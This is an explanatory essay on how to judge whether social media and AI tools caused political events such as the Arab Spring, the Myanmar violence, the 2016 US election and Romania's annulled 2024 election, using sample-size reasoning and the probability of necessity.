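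Using information about participants from before the experiment reduces the number needed. Velez and colleagues adjusted for people's earlier opinions, and their estimate of the covert effect on the hypothetical ballot had a standard error of 1.36 points with 2,566 respondents. The smallest effect they had an 80 percent chance of detecting was therefore about 3.8 points (2.8 × 1.36). To detect 1 point by the same method, they would have needed about 37,000 respondents, and to detect a quarter of a point, nearly 600,000. They emailed 4.97 million voters to get 2,566 respondents, so at that rate a study of nearly 600,000 would take more than a billion emails.

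Researchers can detect smaller changes on an opinion scale than in a yes-or-no vote, so the same study could detect a shift in average opinion as small as 0.034 standard deviations. But they then have to guess how many votes such a shift would change.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they do find. If the true effect on the ballot were a quarter of a point, a study with a standard error of 1.36 points would almost always find nothing significant. Any significant estimate would have to be at least 2.7 points in either direction, more than ten times the true size. If journals and reporters prefer significant results, those are the estimates the public will hear about.

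Platforms can run experiments large enough to detect very small effects, provided the control group is also large. Facebook's 2012 test of its turnout message covered about 15 million people with voting records, but its estimate of the direct effect was imprecise because the control group was so small. Splitting the same people evenly would have allowed Facebook to detect an effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

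Studying spillovers or tipping points takes more people again, because researchers have to randomize whole towns, and residents of the same town resemble one another. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of people studied in each town and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 people per town and a *ρ* of only 0.01, the factor is 11, and the 640,000 people per group become 7 million, spread over 7,000 towns.

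When the outcome is whether a city has a protest, each city counts as a single observation. Protests broke out in 13.4 percent of the 625 Russian cities in the VK study. If researchers had switched on a new network in a random half of those cities, they could have reliably detected only effects of about 8 percentage points or more. A network that raised the chance of a protest by a third, from 13.4 to about 18 percent, would probably have gone undetected.

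## Judging claims about a single event

Suppose a social network raises the chance of a protest in a typical city from 13.4 to about 18 percent. Some of the cities that use the network and then have a protest would have had one anyway, so the average increase does not show whether the network caused the protest in any one of them. Reporters, courts and investigators usually ask about single events, such as whether Facebook caused the Egyptian revolution or whether Russian accounts elected Donald Trump. Answering these questions takes a different calculation and often a different kind of evidence.

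### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, define the probability of necessity. It is the probability that an event would not have happened without an exposure, given that both the exposure and the event did happen. Under two assumptions it depends only on the relative risk, RR, which is the probability of the event with the exposure divided by its probability without it:

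probability of necessity = (RR − 1) / RR.

Suppose 100 towns use a messaging app and 100 otherwise identical towns do not. Riots break out in 10 of the towns with the app and in 5 of the towns without it. The risk ratio (RR) is 2, so the probability of necessity is (2 − 1) / 2, or 50 percent. About 5 of the 10 riots would have happened anyway, but we can't tell from the figures which 5.

Some courts use this threshold. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites a 2004 case in which a federal court in California required evidence of a doubled risk before accepting that silicone implants had caused a particular woman's cancer. If the implants doubled the risk, the probability that they caused her cancer would be 50 percent, the border of "more probable than not".

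A technology can have a large average effect and still be an unlikely cause of any given event, or the reverse.

| | Chance without the technology | Chance with it | Points added | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare riot | 1% | 3% | 2 | 67% |
| Common protest | 60% | 80% | 20 | 25% |

In the VK study's corrected estimate, 10 percent more users raised the chance of a protest by 4.3 points, from 13.4 to 17.7 percent. So if a city with 10 percent more users had a protest in December 2011, there is roughly a one in four chance (4.3 / 17.7, or about 24 percent) that it would not have had one without the extra users. At the top of the plausible range, an increase of 11.6 points, the chance is still only 46 percent.

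### When the formula fails

The formula assumes no confounding. For the invented network that was popular in young cities but had no effect on protest, it would give (42 − 18) / 42, or 57 percent, when the right answer is zero.

It also assumes monotonicity, meaning the exposure never prevents an event that would otherwise have happened. Suppose the messaging app prevents riots in the 5 towns that would have had them without it, because people can check rumors, but starts riots in 10 others. The counts are still 10 riots with the app and 5 without, but the app caused all 10. Without monotonicity, 50 percent is only the lowest possible value, and the true one could be as high as 100 percent. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) notes that data can never show whether monotonicity holds, because nobody sees the same town both with and without the app. The assumption is doubtful for protests,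 since news of a large crowd made some students in Hong Kong stay home.

The people involved in an event may also differ from those in the experiment that measured the risk. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how much this can matter. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug die, against 14 of every 1,000 without it, so the formula gives 2 / 16, or 12.5 percent. Outside the experiment, where patients choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. The experiment implies that if nobody took the drug, 14 in every 1,000 patients would die, or 28 of these 2,000. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users would have survived without the drug, and the probability that it caused their deaths is 100 percent.

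When it is uncertain whether a person was exposed, the probability of causation has to be multiplied by the probability of exposure, according to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013). For example, if there is a 60 percent chance that a rioter saw a false post, and a 50 percent chance that, if he saw it, he would not have rioted without it, the probability that the post caused him to riot is 30 percent.

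### Following the chain of events

We can't observe how often Egypt would have had a revolution with and without Facebook, and for most famous events there is likewise no RR to put into the formula. Claims about these events depend on four kinds of evidence. The easiest to collect is the presence of content, such as posts calling for violence. Evidence of exposure shows that people who took part had seen the content, and evidence of timing shows that they saw it before they acted. Counterfactual evidence, the rarest kind, bears on what they would have done if they hadn't seen it.

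Process tracing combines such evidence for a single case. The researcher lists the links that must connect the suspected cause to the outcome, then looks for traces of each link and of rival explanations. Some traces can rule out an explanation. If a rioter's phone shows that he first opened a false post the day after the riot, reading it was not why he went. Other traces are hard to explain unless the post played a part, such as a message in which a rioter repeats the post's invented detail and tells a friend to meet him outside a mosque.

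A complete causal chain shows how an event happened, but the event might also have happened another way. Someone who took the bus to a march might have walked if there had been no bus. *The Probability of Causation* points out that knowing the mechanism can still narrow the range of possible values for the probability of causation. For the march, it would help to know whether the person lived one kilometer away or thirty.

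### The Arab Spring

The argument over social media and revolution began before the Arab uprisings. Gladwell (2010), in *Small Change*, pointed out that the lunch counter sit-ins Black students began in North Carolina in 1960 spread without email, texting or Facebook. Shirky (2011), in *The Political Power of Social Media*, supported the other side with an example from the Philippines. In January 2001, when loyalists in the Philippine Congress set aside evidence against President Joseph Estrada, people forwarded text messages telling one another to wear black and where to gather. They sent close to seven million texts that week, and Estrada left office within days.

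Shirky also listed failures, including Belarus in 2006 and Iran in 2009, and warned that the debate too often came down to "dueling anecdotes". He expected the main effects to appear over years and decades, through a stronger civil society. In a letter quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Tweeting Toward Freedom?* (2011), Gladwell replied by asking, "did social media solve a problem that actually needed solving?" That is a question about the next best alternative. Earlier revolutions show that revolutions can happen without social media, but not that Egypt's would have happened in January 2011 without it.

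After the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt fell, *Opening Closed Regimes* (Howard, Duffy and colleagues, 2011) analyzed more than 3 million tweets, along with blogs and other sites. Howard and colleagues concluded that social media played a central role and that surges in revolutionary talk often came just before major protests. Their evidence is the content and timing of online talk, and the timing is ambiguous. The share of Tunisian blogs discussing President Ben Ali's leadership rose from 5 percent to 20 percent in a month, but the 20 percent figure is from the day he left office, after four weeks of protest. Tweets about political change in Egypt rose from 2,300 to 230,000 a day in the week before President Mubarak resigned, when huge crowds were already in the streets. Even talk that comes first may only announce a protest that people arranged by other means. Howard and colleagues acknowledge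 that it can be hard to tell whether online talk drove the protests or the protests drove the talk.

In *Blogs and Bullets II*, Aday, Farrell and colleagues (2012) studied who read the material by tracking clicks on links shortened with bit.ly, which were common on Twitter. Most of the clicks came from outside the region, and they concluded that such links did more to inform the outside world than to rally people at home. They also point out that Yemen had one of the most persistent protest movements with about 2 percent of its people online, while the Gulf states had the region's highest internet use and little protest. This comparison is confounded, since the Gulf states are also rich. Aday and colleagues stress that their result does not show that social media was unimportant, because people may have used Facebook or phones without clicking a bit.ly link.

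To learn how protesters heard about a protest, researchers have to survey them. For *Social Media and the Decision to Participate in Political Protest* (2012), Tufekci and Wilson interviewed, less than two weeks after Mubarak resigned, 1,050 people who had joined the demonstrations in Cairo's Tahrir Square. Of these, 48.4 percent had first heard of the protests face to face and 28.3 percent through Facebook. After adjustment for age, education and use of other media, people who used Facebook to communicate about the protests had about 1.4 times the odds of having come on the first day, January 25, compared with those who did not.

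That is evidence of exposure and slight evidence of what would have happened without Facebook. About a third of the sample came on the first day. If 33 percent of the people who did not use Facebook in this way came that day, odds 1.4 times as high would mean that 41 percent of those who did use it this way came then. RR is then about 1.24, and the formula gives a probability of necessity of about 20 percent. This assumes that nothing else made Facebook users more likely to come on the first day, and Tufekci and Wilson marked the estimate as significant only at the 10 percent level. Everyone they interviewed had protested, so the 20 percent applies to coming on the first day instead of later, and the survey cannot show how many protesters would have stayed at home without Facebook. The survey also recruited people through referrals from earlier participants, so people in the sample may have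 resembled each other in how they used media.

Process tracing adds detail about the first day. More than 80,000 people pledged online to attend, according to MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, although earlier online calls to protest had failed. Organizers published starting points and times on Facebook, and one later recalled finding 2,000 to 4,000 people, mostly strangers, waiting at one of them before the start. Such a crowd is hard to explain if the announcement had no effect. But Aouragh and Alexander (2011), in *The Egyptian Experience*, found that most of the organizing was offline. Activists met daily for weeks in a cramped living room and chose sites near mosques in crowded working-class districts, hoping to force the police to spread out. The activists they interviewed rejected the idea that technology had caused the uprising.

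Rinke and Röder (2011), in *Media Ecologies, Communication Culture, and Temporal-Spatial Unfolding*, argue for tracing the process from the earliest opposition activity to the final outcome instead of studying a few dramatic days. For the Egyptian uprising, that means including the decade of strikes and protests that preceded it and the revolution in Tunisia weeks before. It also means noting that the television channel Al Jazeera took up the protesters' cause only once there was a large protest to film.

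Participants' own views of what would have happened without a technology are a weak guide. Aday and colleagues quote Wael Ghonim, who helped run the Facebook page that called for the January 25 protest, as saying that the revolution "would have happened anyway". In a television interview reported by HuffPost, he said that it would not have happened without social media.

Evgeny Morozov, a strong critic of enthusiasm for the internet, accepts that technology helped to mobilize people. In a passage from his book *The Net Delusion*, which appears in Gizmodo's *Stop pretending that social media will democratize the world*, he argues that it could do so only because political and social conditions were already favorable. This is compatible with a high probability of necessity, because an event can require both the technology and favorable conditions. There is good evidence that Facebook helped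 to fill the streets on January 25, but much weaker evidence for its role in the revolution as a whole, because the crowds kept growing after the government cut the internet.

### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar in 2017

In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where most users treated it as the whole internet. The mission did not try to estimate how much violence the posts had caused, but called for an independent and thorough examination of that question.

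A review that Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR and published in November 2018 found that people had used the platform to incite violence and that the company had done too little to prevent it. Amnesty International went further in 2022, arguing that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had ignored repeated warnings and substantially contributed to the abuses.

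These investigations establish that hateful posts circulated on Facebook for years before August 2017. Many people probably saw them, since almost 12 million people followed at least one of the military-linked accounts and pages that Facebook removed in August 2018. The investigations don't establish what would have happened without Facebook. That is hard to estimate because soldiers acting under orders carried out most of the violence, and the army had already driven out more than 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, before Facebook existed.

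Given that history, some campaign against the Rohingya would probably have been possible without Facebook. But it might have been smaller, and fewer civilians might have joined in or approved. Researchers could study these narrower outcomes by comparing nearby villages with and without a mobile signal, or by tracing whether civilians who took part had repeated particular false stories. The evidence could support the claim that Facebook increased civilian participation in the massacre without supporting the claim that Facebook caused the massacre.

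### Russian accounts and the 2016 US election

Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016 by about 78,000 votes across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. If about 39,000 people in the right places, or 0.3 percent of those states' voters, had switched sides, he would have lost. Two Russian operations had tried to help him. A company in St. Petersburg, the Internet Research Agency, ran accounts that posed as Americans, and Russian military intelligence stole Democratic emails, which WikiLeaks published in October.

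In *Cyberwar* (2018), the political communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued that the two operations together probably changed the outcome. Her most specific evidence is a chain of events that began with the stolen emails. The emails included excerpts from Hillary Clinton's paid speeches, a moderator used one in a question at the second debate, and people who watched the later debates became more likely to think that Clinton said one thing in public and another in private. This is process tracing, and each link has some support, but the last one, from that impression to a vote, depends on survey correlations. Other news also hurt Clinton that month, notably the FBI director's October 28 letter about a new review of emails.

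A 2023 study by Eady and colleagues linked the Twitter accounts of about 1,500 Americans to surveys taken during the 2016 campaign. It found no meaningful relationship between seeing posts from the Russian accounts and changes in opinion or vote. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and most of those who saw a lot were strong Republicans, whose opinions and votes had little room to shift further.

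A count of posts or views measures how much content was available. It doesn't show who read the content, who believed it or who already agreed with it. Facebook estimated that content from the Internet Research Agency might have reached 126 million people, and many commentators treated that number as a measure of influence. The number included anyone who might have had at least one such post in their feed over about two years. Facebook also estimated that this content made up about one in every 23,000 items people could have seen there.

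The study by Eady and colleagues is good evidence against a large effect of Russian tweets, but it does not prove that Russia had no effect. With 1,500 people split evenly between exposed and unexposed, the sample-size formula used earlier gives a smallest reliably detectable difference of about 7 points in a yes-or-no vote. Adjusting for earlier answers would lower that threshold, but the shift that would have reversed the election was about 25 times smaller than 7 points. The study also did not cover Facebook, Instagram or the stolen emails. Without monotonicity, the posts could even have changed the election result with an average effect of zero, if they won over voters in Wisconsin and put off as many in California.

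In a race this close, many factors were probably each necessary to the outcome. If the FBI director's letter, the campaigns' choice of states to visit and the stolen emails had each moved half a percent of the vote, each would have a probability of necessity near 100 percent. These probabilities are not shares of the credit, so they need not add up to 100 percent.

### The 2024 riots in England

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in northwest England. Within hours, posts on X gave the attacker a false name and described him as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, though he was born in Cardiff. The next evening a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport. Over the following week riots spread to more than 20 towns and cities, and rioters attacked hotels housing asylum seekers.

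The content was false, many people saw it, and it came before the first riot. The rioters' choice of a mosque as the target also fits the false story, which makes a causal link more convincing than timing alone would. The later riots are harder to explain by the false story. A judge allowed the press to name the attacker on August 1, but the worst violence came on the weekend of August 3 and 4. Either the rioters had not heard the correction or the false name was no longer motivating them.

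England's police inspectorate reported in 2025 that it had found no conclusive evidence that any group had planned the disorder. It cited deprivation and distrust of the police, as well as online posts, which it thought had spread the unrest. The week can be compared with at least three counterfactuals: the same week without the false name, without X and its rivals, or without organizers who used messaging groups to announce targets. The riots might have happened without the false name even if they could not have happened without social media, because people had other rumors to share.

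Research on average effects is only a rough guide to a single event. Müller and Schwarz found that attacks on refugees fell by 70 percent during German internet outages. Taken literally, this gives the internet as a whole a probability of necessity of 70 percent, meaning a 70 percent chance that a given attack would not have happened without it. But that estimate rests on a handful of incidents, and a national wave of riots after the murder of three children is a different kind of event.

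### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024, with 22.9 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Ten days later the president released intelligence documents that described payments to people who promoted Georgescu. They also described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become highly active two weeks before the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on December 6.

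The documents contain evidence of the campaign's content, coordination and timing, but no estimate of how many votes it won. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, so the campaign would have had to bring him roughly one in six of his 2.1 million votes to make the difference between reaching the runoff and missing it. Somewhat fewer would have been enough if some of those people would otherwise have voted for the third-placed candidate.

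That is not impossible for an unknown candidate in a crowded field, where voters are easier to move. But a popular candidate would also surge on TikTok, since real supporters make and share videos. When Romania reran the election in May 2025, without Georgescu, another nationalist won 41 percent in the first round. This suggests that much of the demand for such a candidate was real, although anger at the annulment may have won him some votes.

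Another question is who sponsored the campaign. Romanian journalists at Snoop reported in December 2024 that one of the governing parties had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. If so, even a good estimate of what TikTok added would overstate what Russia added. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone, and noted that the effect of an online campaign is hard to prove.

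### Two cases that involve AI

On January 1, 2025, a US Army special forces soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck packed with fireworks and fuel, and the truck then exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police published questions he had asked ChatGPT in the days before about explosives and how to set them off. In his notes, he called the explosion a wake-up call to the country.

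The logs are stronger evidence of content, exposure and timing than is available in any of the social media cases, because they record what one attacker asked and when. They are weak evidence that ChatGPT was necessary for the attack. The attacker had military training, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT's answers repeated information already public on the internet. Compared with using a search engine, the probability of necessity is probably low, though it could be higher for a version of the attack that depended on a detail he would have struggled to find. Nothing published suggests that ChatGPT persuaded him to act. Supporting that claim would require conversations about his motives.

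In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed an AI-generated version of the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Irish media reported that the video had close to 30,000 views before Meta removed it. Connolly won with 63 percent of the vote, almost 490,000 votes ahead. The view count is useful here because it limits how many votes she could have lost through those views. If every view had been a different supporter who stayed at home, her lead would have shrunk by about 6 percent. Copies elsewhere might raise that figure, but not enough to threaten the result.

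The video could not have changed who won, but it was still an attempt to deceive voters about whether their candidate was standing. In Romania's first round, 2,740 votes separated second place from third, so a fake with a fraction of the video's audience could have decided who reached the runoff.

### Causing an event and being responsible for it

A person can cause an event without being responsible for it. Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor who set himself on fire in December 2010, may well have been necessary to the uprisings that followed, but few people would hold him responsible for the deaths in Libya's civil war.

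A person can also be responsible for an event without being a necessary cause of it. Suppose two people independently post the same false rumor, each to an audience large enough to start a riot. If either had not posted, the other's post would still have started the riot, so the probability of necessity for each is zero. Yet both lied, and it would be odd to excuse each because of the other. Responsibility depends on what people knew, what they intended and what they could have prevented.

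The law often does not require proof that an act changed the outcome. English courts jailed people for stirring up racial hatred in posts during the 2024 riots, an offense that does not require proof that any reader rioted. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election over breaches of campaign transparency and funding rules, and did not have to find that Georgescu would otherwise have lost. Under the UN's principles on business and human rights, a company that contributes to an abuse shares the duty to put it right, even if others would have committed the abuse without it.

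Amnesty's evidence that Facebook ignored warnings from Myanmar therefore bears mainly on responsibility, and it still matters even if the army would have attacked the Rohingya anyway. For companies that make chatbots, too, fault is a separate question from whether the technology made an attack possible. A developer may have made an attack possible without being at fault if the attacker used a harmless-looking answer that no one could have expected to help him. But a developer that knows its model is coaching people in violence and leaves it running is at fault, even if they could all have found the same advice in a library.
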